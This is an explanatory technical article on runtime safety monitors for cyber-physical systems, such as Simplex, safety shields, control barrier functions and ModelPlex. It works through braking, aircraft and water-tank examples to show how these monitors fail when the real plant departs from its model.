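# Runtime safety monitors and failures outside the plant model

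## What a runtime monitor does and what a plant model can leave out

A runtime monitor checks some property of a machine while it operates and triggers a response when the check fails. Engineers add one when they want to use a controller they cannot fully verify, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle. Before an action takes effect, the monitor predicts its consequences using a plant model, which is a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings. If the monitor predicts harm, a simpler controller takes over. Some AI safety researchers want to check the actions of AI systems in general in the same way. All of these monitors depend on the plant model and may miss dangers that it leaves out.

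### The monitor, the controller and the fallback

Cyber-physical systems are computers that observe the physical world through sensors and act on it through actuators such as motors, valves and brakes. The physical part they control is called the plant. Its state is the set of quantities that, together with the inputs, are enough to calculate what it will do next. For a delivery robot that carries parcels along a pavement, the plant is the robot with its load, on whatever ground it is crossing. For avoiding collisions, its state consists of its speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle ahead.

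The robot repeats the same loop ten times a second. Software estimates the state from sensor readings. The primary controller, here a learned one that picks the route and speed, proposes an action. The monitor calculates whether the robot could still stop in time after carrying out that action. If it could, the proposal goes to the motors unchanged; otherwise the fallback, an emergency brake, replaces it.

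A robot that moves at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so it can stop before an obstacle at distance *d* as long as *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. At a top speed of 2 metres per second and a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is one metre. The robot covers another 0.2 metres between checks, so it has to start braking when the obstacle is 1.2 metres away. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues proved a braking rule of this kind for a vehicle approaching a wall. Working on the proof revealed how often their monitor had to check.

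The states that satisfy the inequality form the safe set. According to the model, the plant can stay safe indefinitely from any state in this set. This is a stricter condition than not having crashed yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer avoid the crash.

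Runtime assurance designs use a trusted monitor and fallback to bound the behaviour of an untrusted controller. The Simplex architecture, safety shields and control barrier functions are variants that differ in how they compute the check and the replacement action. They are attractive because engineers don't have to examine the internals of the primary controller. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, verifying safety gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the work when they change it. According to Slagel and colleagues, this approach assumes that the monitor detects trouble early enough for the fallback to correct it and that the fallback can be trusted. Both assumptions are predictions about the plant, so engineers have to justify the plant model instead of the controller.

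### What counts as an unmodelled failure mode

No model matches its plant exactly, and designers allow for that. A common method, which Hobbs and colleagues set out, adds a term for unknown influences to the equation of motion:

*ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*₁(*x*)*u* + *g*₂(*x*)*w*

Here *x* is the state, *ẋ* its rate of change, *u* the control input and *w* whatever the designer cannot predict. The function *f* describes how the plant moves by itself, *g*₁ how it responds to *u*, and *g*₂ how it responds to *w*. The designer assumes that *w* stays within a fixed set *W* and builds the monitor so that the plant remains safe for every *w* in *W*. The robustness margin is the amount of mismatch that *W* allows.

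The robot's designer might allow for a forward push of up to 0.4 metres per second squared from wind or a gentle slope. In the worst case, the robot then brakes at only 1.6 metres per second squared instead of 2, and its stopping distance grows from 1 metre to 1.25. Adding the 0.2 metres it travels between checks brings the total to 1.45 metres, so the designer sets the brake to come on at 1.5.

An unmodelled failure mode is a way of failing that the plant model does not cover, even with its robustness margin. In terms of the equation, the plant reaches a harmful state by a path that no *w* in *W* could have produced. A tailwind that lengthens the robot's stop by ten centimetres is noise within the margin, because the monitor already brakes early enough to allow for it.

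A software bug is a different problem from a gap in the plant model. Suppose the monitor's program mistakes centimetres for inches and treats an obstacle 150 centimetres away as if it were 381 centimetres away. Under the model, the monitor should brake, but the program fails to carry out the model's calculation. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that the two problems need different checks. Engineers can, in principle, check a program against its specification with perfect accuracy, but they need judgement and evidence to decide whether the assumptions about the environment are true. Bloomfield and Rushby consider writing down those assumptions one of the most fault-prone parts of system engineering.

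A correct program with a correct proof can therefore still have a failure mode that the model leaves out. Platzer (2019) illustrates this in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* with a verified model of a bouncing ball. If someone renames the file "car" and runs the proof again, the proof still succeeds, but it doesn't make any car safer.

One reason not to choose an enormous margin is that it causes false alarms. A robot that brakes for everything within ten metres can't deliver parcels, so its owner will switch the monitor off. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of an automatic system that pulls F-16 fighters away from the ground, one pilot expected pilots to disable it after a single needless pull-up.

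A margin also covers only the kinds of error that its designer wrote into the equations. The guarantees in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) cover bounded model errors that enter the equations through a known channel, including the effects of some missing dynamics. The paper states that they do not generally cover measurement noise, the effects of checking at intervals, or errors in how strongly the controls act on the plant.

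### Five places where the model can be wrong

A model can be wrong in its parameter values, the size of the disturbances it allows for, its structure, the sensed state, and the effect of the fallback.

An error in a *parameter value* means that the equations are right but contain a wrong number. If the robot's brake pads wear down and it slows at 1 metre per second squared instead of 2, it needs two metres to stop, but the monitor still brakes at 1.5 metres. Platzer's bouncing ball example has the same kind of error. The proof assumes that the ball loses no speed when it hits the ground, so a monitor derived from that proof rejects the motion of every real ball.

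The *size of disturbances* is wrong when the model includes an influence but sets its limit too low. A slope of two degrees adds about 0.34 metres per second squared to the robot's forward acceleration, which is within the allowance of 0.4. A loading ramp of six degrees adds about 1.0, and the robot again needs about two metres to stop. Errors in parameters and disturbances are the easiest to study because an experimenter only has to change a number. *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports tests in which a standard safety filter failed to keep an aircraft within its flight limits when either external disturbances or substantial parameter errors were added to the equations.

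A model's *structure* is wrong when its equations omit a mechanism or an interaction. The robot's model treats the robot and its load as one rigid body. If the load is a half-full drum of water, the water can surge forward as the robot brakes and push it into the person it was stopping for. Even if every constant in the model is accurate, the model has no variable for the water's movement. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that failures in complex systems often come from unanticipated interactions among parts that each work correctly.

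Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, use an imaginary universe of two planets to explain the difference between an imprecise model and an incomplete one. If the planets are lumpy and the model treats them as points, its predictions are slightly off, and better measurements of the planets' mass will improve them. If there is a third planet that nobody has seen, more data of the expected sort will not add it to the model, and someone has to rewrite the model. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, similarly conclude that better calibration of a learned model's probabilities cannot recover a hazard that the model does not represent.

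The boundary is blurred, as Gansch and Adee admit. A generous allowance for unknown pushes might happen to cover the surging water, even if nobody considered water when setting it. But that would be luck, because a designer who does not know of the mechanism has no basis for choosing a large enough allowance.

Errors in the *sensed state* concern where things are, not how they behave. The robot's laser beam passes through a glass door and reflects off a wall six metres behind it, so the braking calculation is correct but starts from a false distance. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same distinction when they divide a machine's model of the world into a local model of the immediate surroundings, which the sensors build, and a domain model of how things move and interact. They write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model".

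The margin can cover small sensing errors, like any other bounded error. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that one type of filter keeps its guarantee up to a threshold of uncertainty about the state. Beyond that threshold, the guarantee holds only for an enlarged safe set, so the plant may leave the original one. A glass door causes a large sensing error, and it is likely to mislead the primary controller too, because the controller steers by the same laser. When one fault or false assumption defeats both the controller and its monitor, engineers call it a common-cause failure. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns of this where a filter shares a corrupted camera stream or map with the planner it checks.

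The last place where the model can leave something out is the *effect of the fallback*. The robot's monitor is built on the assumption that a stationary robot is safe. It detects a pedestrian in good time, the brake works, and the robot stops on a tram line. This assumption is strictly part of the domain model too, but it needs separate treatment because every intervention ends with the fallback. A monitor can detect a danger correctly, respond early, and still cause an accident. The fallback may also fail to happen as commanded. For this reason, the widely used method of hazard analysis that *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes covers unsafe commands separately from sound commands that the machine does not receive or does not execute properly.

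One event can involve several of the five places. The designers of the F-16 system had to guard against a navigation unit failure that would make the aircraft roll upside down and then "pull up" into the ground. In that case the sensed state is wrong, and the error makes the fallback itself dangerous.

### A wrong model and a wrong specification

A monitor needs both a model, which predicts what will happen, and a specification, which defines the outcomes the monitor must prevent. If the specification is wrong, the monitor enforces the wrong property, even if the model's predictions are perfect.

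Suppose the robot's specification requires only that it never touch an obstacle. The robot stops without touching anything, but it blocks a building's only fire exit. The model predicted this correctly, but the specification did not prohibit blocking an exit. A specification can also prohibit too much. A system that enforced only a minimum distance from the ground would stop an aircraft from landing, and Hobbs and colleagues list among the F-16 system's requirements that it must not activate during landings.

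We can tell the two errors apart by imagining that a perfect predictor replaces the plant model while the specification stays the same. If the monitor would then prevent the harm, the model was at fault. In the tram line example it would, because its predictions would include the collision and the specification forbids collisions. In the fire exit example the monitor still would not prevent the harm, so the specification was at fault. Better physics, wider margins and better sensors can help when the model is wrong, but they cannot fix a wrong specification.

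### Kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence help show how monitors perform when the danger lies outside the model, and each is limited. Proofs establish what a monitor guarantees if its model holds, and they identify the assumptions that could allow a failure if they are wrong. Experiments with deliberately wrong models measure how fast the protection degrades, but only for errors that the experimenters thought of. Accident reports trace failures that designers had not foreseen, often second by second, but don't count the times a monitor worked. Field measurements compare a model's prediction with a recording of the same event, as grid operators can do after a disturbance, and show how large the mismatch is in ordinary practice. Service records are the only source of actual failure rates, but they require a great deal of operating time. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that a system that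 has run for a given number of hours without failure has, without other information, only about an even chance of running for as many again.

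## Theory: what the safety proofs guarantee and what they assume

A safety proof for a runtime monitor shows that the plant will stay out of forbidden states as long as certain assumptions hold. The largest assumption is that the plant behaves as the model describes. Simplex, safety shields and control barrier functions each use the model differently, so they fail in different ways when a danger lies outside it.

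### Simplex: switching while the fallback can still recover

Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that factories could upgrade their control software without risking production. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a line manager who refused a tested improvement because the last change to the control program had brought the process down. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output, which does not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the copies, the system still uses the old version's output, and if they upgrade the majority, it uses the new version's output even when a bug has made it wrong.

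Simplex runs a trusted controller alongside a new one and switches control to the trusted one when the new one drives the plant towards an unsafe state. The new controller can be a neural network or a software upgrade. Crenshaw (2008) describes the design more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

The switching rule depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the plant safe. This is the safe set for one particular fallback. Hobbs and colleagues point out that its size and shape depend on the controller. A robot whose fallback can steer as well as brake can recover from states in which a robot that only brakes would crash.

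A designer first chooses a fallback and uses the plant model to calculate its recoverable region. If the equations and the safety limits are linear, a standard optimisation method produces both the fallback and the switching rule. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) reports that no such direct method exists for nonlinear plants, and that this has kept Simplex from wider use. The designer then works out every state that the plant could reach before the next check, whatever the primary controller commands. The primary controller keeps control only if all of those states are recoverable.

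The monitor has to switch to the fallback early because a moving plant can be beyond recovery before it hits anything. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare Simplex to a driving instructor's car with a second set of brakes. The instructor can let the student drive only while those brakes would still prevent an accident. Musau and colleagues also note that a safe switching rule is easy to design, since the monitor could use the fallback all the time. Keeping the primary controller in charge for as long as possible is harder. Designers therefore have a reason to move the switch towards the edge of the recoverable region, where a small error in the model is enough to make recovery impossible.

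Slagel and colleagues divided the safety proof into three conditions and checked by machine that together they are sufficient:

1. The plant starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or the plant is in a state that the fallback can handle.
2. While the primary controller runs, the plant stays safe. If the monitor's condition fails, the plant is still in a state that the fallback can handle when the next check comes.
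3. From any such state, the fallback keeps the plant safe for as long as it runs.

An engineer has to prove the second and third conditions from equations of motion. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues applied the rule to a drone that follows another drone. Their switching condition contains the minimum and maximum speeds of both drones, the follower's braking rate and the time between checks. If the assumed minimum speed is above zero, the proof does not cover a leader that hits a power line and stops.

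### Black-box simplex: checking the fallback's plan at runtime

Verifying a fallback in advance is often the most difficult part of Simplex. Mehmood and colleagues remove that step by checking each of the fallback's plans before relying on it. Their monitor, which they call the decision module, always keeps one complete escape plan in storage. Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
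2. The fallback adds a sequence of further commands that should bring the plant to safety after that first command.
3. The decision module uses the plant model to predict where the whole sequence would lead under every disturbance that the model allows. It accepts the sequence only if the plant stays safe throughout and can then safely repeat the last command forever.
4. If the decision module accepts the sequence, it stores it and sends the first command to the plant. If it rejects the sequence or runs out of time, it sends the next command from the plan it already has.

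The proof is a short induction. The plant starts with a safe plan. In every cycle, the decision module either replaces the current plan with another safe one or carries out the current plan's next command, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe. The plant therefore always has a safe plan to follow, even if both controllers produce arbitrary output.

Mehmood and colleagues tried this on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback used neural networks derived from a collision avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. When these networks flew three aircraft without the decision module, two of the aircraft passed within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. In a test with 15 aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet.

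That last result was possible because the simulated aircraft followed the equations that the decision module used for its predictions. Real aircraft would not clear a limit by half a foot so reliably. The 1,500-foot limit leaves room for error, since the standard threshold for a near mid-air collision is 500 feet horizontally. But the method uses up any spare distance beyond the limit, which might absorb a prediction error. In a test with four aircraft, the neural networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart, and black-box simplex reduced this to 1,600 feet. Mehmood and colleagues count this as an improvement because the aircraft could fly more direct routes.

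So black-box simplex requires less trust in the fallback and more in the model. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions require an accurate model, but they don't consider this too much of a burden because traditional control theory requires one too.

### Safety shields: computing the allowed actions in advance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It describes the program's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the possible next states for each action in each state.

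Their running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to one litre flows out, and between one and two litres flow in if the valve is open. The learning program opens and closes the valve to save energy. The designer writes the safety requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

G means "always" and ∧ means "and", so the tank must never run dry or overflow. Two more requirements make the valve keep each new setting for at least three seconds, which limits wear.

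The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of how the water level can change from one second to the next. It lists the possible changes without their probabilities. An algorithm combines the abstraction with the requirements into a game with 602 states. One player chooses the valve setting, and an imaginary opponent chooses how the water responds from the changes the abstraction allows.

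The algorithm then works backwards from the states that violate a requirement. It marks those states, then marks every state from which the opponent can reach a marked state whatever the first player does. It repeats the second step until it finds no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the game inside it. For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in six litres, so from 94 litres the tank could reach 100.

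Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded program never violates the requirements as long as the abstraction includes everything the real environment can do. If the observed behaviour contradicts the abstraction, the game they use to construct the shield moves to a "paradise state", which counts as a permanent win for the shield. They justify this by noting that the shield only needs to work in environments that match the abstraction.

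Suppose the tank cracks and loses an extra two litres per second. When the readings fall faster than the abstraction allows, the game enters the paradise state, in which every action counts as safe. A shield built exactly this way would then stop restricting the valve while the tank drained. An engineer can program a default response instead. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) recommends one, such as braking or landing, for states outside the winning region. The proof does not show that the default will work, because it would have to rely on the model that the readings have just contradicted.

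A shield that guards against everything possible may forbid too much. A drone can never rule out that another aircraft will behave wildly, so a strict shield might keep it on the ground. Probabilistic shields accept a small risk instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action *a* in state *s* as

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *p*(*s*′)

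Here *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′, and *p*(*s*′) is the lowest probability of an accident the program could achieve from that state. The sum runs over all possible next states. The shield allows the action if its risk is below a threshold, such as 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky one.

The shield's threshold does not limit the total risk, even when every probability in the model is correct. Koenighofer and colleagues explain that the shield calculates the risk of each action by assuming the program will take the safest possible actions from then on. If the program instead takes another permitted risk at every step, its risk over the whole journey can exceed the threshold.

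Shields also depend on choices the designer makes before the calculation starts. A full model usually has far too many states to analyse, so designers keep only the features they consider relevant to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) analysed fragments at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full models. Koenighofer and colleagues give temperature as an example of a feature a delivery drone's shield can ignore. If cold weakens the battery and the drone can no longer climb over a building, the shield has no variable that would reveal the danger. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user also writes the function that translates sensor readings into states of the model, and the proof takes that function as given.

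### Control barrier functions: changing the command as little as possible

A control barrier function turns safety into a single number. The designer chooses a function *h* of the state *x* that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. The filter then limits how fast *h* may fall:

*ḣ* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

Here *ḣ* is the rate of change of *h*, and *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. When *h* is large, the plant is far from danger and *h* can fall quickly, but *h* cannot fall further once it reaches zero. A plant that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it.

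The plant model connects this condition to the controls. For a plant that obeys *ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*₁(*x*)*u*, the condition becomes

∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*₁(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*))

where ∇*h* is the gradient of *h*, which describes how *h* changes with each part of the state. In every control cycle the filter looks for the input *u* that satisfies this inequality and is closest to the primary controller's command *u*₀. Closeness means the smallest value of ‖*u* − *u*₀‖². Because the squared distance is quadratic and the inequality is linear in *u*, this is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safety on the Fly*, describe the same filter with the sign of the function reversed.

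For example, a robot might drive at speed *v* towards an obstacle at distance *d*, with brakes that can slow it at 5 metres per second squared. The distance alone would not work as a barrier function, because its rate of change is −*v* and the brakes cannot change *v* instantly. The designer can instead subtract the stopping distance and use *h* = *d* − *v*²/10. If *α*(*h*) = *h*, the filter keeps the robot's acceleration at or below 5(*h*/*v* − 1).

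At 10 metres per second and 20 metres from the obstacle, *h* is 10 and the acceleration limit is zero, so the robot may keep its speed but not increase it. At the same speed and 15 metres away, it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres, it must brake at 5 metres per second squared, the maximum in the model. This filter intervenes gradually, whereas Simplex would do nothing and then brake fully. Both assume that the robot can achieve that maximum braking rate.

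Finding a suitable *h* for a more complicated machine is difficult, because at every point of the safe set some input within the actuators' limits must satisfy the inequality. Knoedler and colleagues construct *h* during operation by simulating a chosen control policy and recording how close the plant comes to violating a constraint. The simulation must run long enough to include the moment when the plant comes closest. A robot that brakes from 10 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared stops after two seconds, so a two-second simulation is just long enough. If the surface allows only half that braking rate, the real robot is still moving at 5 metres per second after two seconds.

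### The common form of the guarantee

The three designs lead to theorems of the same form. Let *B*(plant) be the set of all histories that the real plant could produce, and let *B*(model, *W*) be the set of histories that the model predicts when disturbances stay within *W*. The theorem then reads:

The plant always satisfies the safety property if *B*(plant) ⊆ *B*(model, *W*), the plant starts in the safe set, and sensing, timing and the fallback meet the proof's assumptions.

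The symbol ⊆ means that every history in the first set is also in the second. This can hold even when the model is imprecise. For example, a model in which the robot brakes at some unknown rate between 2 and 6 metres per second squared covers a robot that brakes at 5. A more precise model that fixes the rate at exactly 5 does not cover a robot that brakes at 4.9.

If the plant can do something that the model excludes, the theorem no longer applies. The plant may still stay safe, either by chance or because the primary controller avoids the danger by itself, but safety may then depend on that unverified controller.

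The designs differ in the details of their other assumptions:

| Design | Plant | Sensing | Timing | Fallback or replacement action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The model covers the plant's motion under the fallback, and under any primary command until the next check | The true state, or an estimate within a known error | A check at fixed maximum intervals, followed by a prompt switch | A verified controller that keeps the plant safe from every recoverable state |
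| Black-box simplex | The model's predictions include every state that a command could lead to | The true state, or an estimate within a known error | Stored commands take effect on schedule, even if a check runs late | A safe plan at the start, and plans that end with a command the plant can safely repeat forever |
| Safety shield | The abstraction includes every sequence of observations that the plant can produce | A correct translation of sensor readings into model states | One decision for each time step of the model | At least one safe action at the start, and actuators that carry out the chosen action |
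| Control barrier function | The equations are accurate, or their errors stay within *W* | The true state, or an estimate within a known error | Continuous control, or updates fast enough to approximate it | An input within the actuators' limits that satisfies the inequality everywhere in the safe set |

Engineers can test some of these assumptions directly. *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the filter's computing time is negligible, and reports a measured time of about 1 millisecond on a test platform that updates its commands every 100 milliseconds. No comparable measurement can show that a model includes everything the plant might do. For example, the Simplex system that Musau and colleagues built for small racing cars predicts that an opposing car will keep its speed and direction for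 a short time. Even if that prediction held in thousands of encounters, it could still fail in the next one.

### A robot on a slippery surface

A braking example shows what happens when the plant assumption fails. A delivery robot drives at 10 metres per second and travels 2 metres in the 0.2 seconds between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. The designer assumes that it then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs another 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. The monitor therefore triggers the brake 12 metres from an obstacle.

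One morning the path is wet and covered with leaves, so the tyres can slow the robot at only 2.5 metres per second squared. It now needs 2 + 20 = 22 metres to stop. The monitor still brakes at 12 metres, which leaves 10 metres after the delay. The robot hits the obstacle at √(10² − 2 × 2.5 × 10) = √50, or about 7 metres per second.

Other false assumptions can cause a similar collision on a dry path. If the delay is 0.4 seconds instead of 0.2, the robot has 8 metres left when it starts to brake and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second. A sensor that overstates the distance by 2 metres leads to the same impact speed.

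A cautious designer might add a margin by assuming a braking rate of only 4 metres per second squared. The monitor then brakes at 2 + 12.5 = 14.5 metres, and the robot stops in time on any surface that allows at least that rate. On the wet leaves, however, it still hits the obstacle at √(10² − 2 × 2.5 × 12.5) = √37.5, or about 6 metres per second. The extra 2.5 metres reduce the impact speed only slightly because the mismatch is larger than the designer expected.

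### How robust versions trade caution for tolerance

Each design has a robust version that replaces the single prediction with a range of predictions and guards against the worst of them. For a control barrier function, the designer adds a term for the unknown influence *w* and requires the inequality to hold for every *w* in *W*:

∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*₁(*x*)*u*) + min ∇*h*(*x*) · *g*₂(*x*)*w* ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*))

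The minimum is over all *w* in *W*. If *W* includes zero disturbance, the minimum is zero or negative, so the input *u* has to compensate for it. A larger *W* therefore forces the filter to intervene earlier or more strongly.

Abate and colleagues built a robust version of Simplex for a spacecraft that must keep an instrument pointed within a permitted angle. They assume that unknown torques on the spacecraft stay within a fixed range. At each update, their filter calculates a region that contains every state the spacecraft could reach under the desired command. It then predicts all the states that could follow if the fallback took over. The filter allows the command if every predicted state keeps the instrument within the permitted angle and the final states all lie in a small region that the engineers have already proved safe. Otherwise the fallback acts. Assuming a wider range of torques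 enlarges the predicted regions, so the filter rejects more commands.

Uncertainty also grows with the length of the prediction. In one test of black-box simplex with seven simulated robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed an error of up to 0.02 in each coordinate of position and velocity at every step. With their time step of 0.3 seconds, the position error could reach about 0.64 in each direction after 12 steps. That is more than a third of the 1.7 minimum distance required between robots.

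A margin lowers the speed at which the delivery robot can drive. For each of four designs, the table's third column gives the highest speed the monitor allows if the robot can never be sure of more than 12 clear metres ahead. The last two columns give the speed at impact if the robot approaches at 10 metres per second and the monitor brakes at the distance in the second column.

| Assumed braking rate (m/s²) | Monitor brakes at (m) | Top speed with 12 m clear (m/s) | Impact speed on wet leaves, 2.5 m/s² | Impact speed on ice, 1 m/s² |
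|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 10 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 14.5 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 18.7 | 7.9 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| 2.5 | 22 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.7 |

If the monitor allows for wet leaves, the robot must drive more than a quarter slower on every dry day, and it would still hit an obstacle on ice at 7.7 metres per second. To allow for ice as well, the monitor would have to start braking 52 metres before an obstacle. Methods that limit only the probability of an accident can be less cautious, but Knoedler and colleagues note that they usually require the probability of each disturbance.

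The designer also needs limits for *W*, which Knoedler and colleagues suggest estimating from data. If the data come from summer drives, the estimate may describe dry paths very well but not account for ice.

### Why there is no bound outside the margin

The table might suggest that a monitor degrades gradually outside its margin, so that a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly worse result. In this example the impact speed does change smoothly. If the designer assumes a braking rate of *a*₀ and the surface provides a lower rate *a*, a robot that approaches at speed *v* hits the obstacle at

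*v* √(1 − *a*/*a*₀)

Impact speed rises fastest when braking first falls below the assumed rate. A braking rate 1% below the assumed one leads to an impact at 10% of the original speed, and a rate 4% below it leads to an impact at 20%.

This formula is not part of the safety theorem, which covers only braking rates of *a*₀ or more. It comes from a second model, in which the robot slides in a straight line, slows down at a constant rate and starts braking after exactly 0.2 seconds. On real leaves, the wheels might lock and the robot might spin into the road. The formula would then be wrong too, and the original proof does not bound the error.

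Gradual changes in speed can also have abrupt consequences. If the robot is approaching a canal instead of a wall, it falls in whether it reaches the edge at 1 metre per second or 7.

A guarantee for larger errors requires another theorem with a wider model, as *Safety Under State Uncertainty* proves for sensing errors. For the robot, a second theorem might establish that it never hits anything at more than 7.1 metres per second as long as the surface allows it to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more. This could help the designer decide how much padding the robot needs. The second guarantee doesn't hold on ice either, and unless some other monitor checks the model, the robot will drive onto the ice at full speed.

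## Theory: whether a monitor can detect that its own model is wrong

The safety proofs hold only while the plant behaves as its model predicts, so a natural step is to have the monitor check the model as well as the action. The monitor already receives measurements many times a second. It can compare each one with the model's prediction and raise an alarm when they disagree.

### ModelPlex: turning a proof into a check on measurements

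ModelPlex (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) is a method for deriving such a monitor from the safety proof. The monitor is designed to test at every step whether the real machine still fits the model.

The model has to be a hybrid system, which combines a controller's sudden decisions with differential equations for the motion between them. The method has four steps:

1. Engineers write the model as a program *α*, in which the controller makes a choice and the plant then moves for a while. With a theorem prover called KeYmaera X they prove *A* → [*α*\*]*S*. This means that if *A* is true at the start, *S* stays true however often *α* repeats and whatever choices it makes.
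2. They then ask whether a run of *α* could lead from one set of measurements, *x*, to the next, *x*⁺. In the prover's logic this is ⟨*α*⟩(*x* = *x*⁺), or "some run of *α* ends with the values *x*⁺".
3. The prover converts the question into ordinary arithmetic, without differential equations, and proves the conversion correct.
4. During operation, the monitor puts the two latest samples into the formula. If the formula is true, the step is one the model allows, and the safety proof applies to it.

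The difficult reasoning happens before the machine starts, so the monitor only has to evaluate a formula. That formula is written for infinitely precise numbers, which no processor has. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) therefore presents a chain of proofs from the model down to machine code and tests the result on commodity robots. The proofs do not establish that the physical environment behaves as modelled, and the monitors check that while the robot runs.

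ModelPlex produces two kinds of monitor. A controller monitor checks a decision before it takes effect. A model monitor checks the motion that followed. Platzer's bouncing ball, whose model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it hits the ground, shows both. The model treats the bounce as the control decision, so the controller monitor requires *v*⁺ = −*v* at height zero: the ball must leave the ground as fast as it arrived. The main condition of the model monitor is

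2*g*(*x*⁺ − *x*) = *v*² − (*v*⁺)²

where *x* is the height, *v* the speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a ball falls from rest at 5 metres and *g* is 10. It hits the ground at 10 metres per second, and a real ball might rebound at 8. The controller monitor expects 10 and raises an alarm. In the model monitor, the left side is −100 and the right side is −64, so that check fails too.

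The plant in *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) is a pair of cars, one following the other. The controller monitor lets the rear car choose its acceleration freely while the gap is large enough and requires it to brake otherwise. Strauss and Mitsch simulated a faulty controller that kept the rear car accelerating for one step too many, and the monitor raised an alarm while braking would still have prevented the collision. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the same kind of check to a neural network that drives a car.

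Strauss and Mitsch left tyre friction out of their equations of motion because it would have made the proof much harder. They also describe how simulation can expose a flawed model. If two cars collide and the monitor raised no alarm beforehand, the model is at fault. This method is useful in a simulator, where a collision does no harm.

A model monitor also needs a tolerance, and if the tolerance is too large, the monitor misses real deviations. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the approach to Autoware, a software package for self-driving vehicles, and includes how to choose tolerances among its experimental questions.

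### What the recovery theorems prove

An alarm helps only if something can still be done. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove one recovery theorem for each kind of monitor.

If the controller monitor rejects a decision, the fallback can replace it before it reaches the motors, so the plant is still in a safe state when the fallback acts. The theorem shows that the plant stays safe as long as the model allows the fallback's decision and the plant then moves as the model predicts.

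Suppose the samples fit the model up to state *μ* and the next sample, *ν*, does not. The theorem for model violations shows that the plant would have stayed safe if the fallback had taken over at *μ*, but the monitor detects the violation only at *ν*, after the plant has moved. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge this condition, writing that such violations would be recoverable "in the model" if the fallback intervened when the violation began. The theorem also assumes that the plant follows the model's equations again once the fallback takes over. That may be true if a brief gust of wind caused the alarm, but if the cause was worn brakes, the equations will still be wrong while the fallback is braking.

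### Imperfect actuators and noisy sensors

The 2018 paper also extends the method to machines whose full state the monitor cannot measure. If the wheels may slip a little, the monitor cannot observe the true braking force, so it checks whether any slip within the allowed range would explain the measured change in speed. If the sensors are noisy, it checks whether any true values close enough to the readings would fit the model. The monitor raises an alarm only when no such explanation exists.

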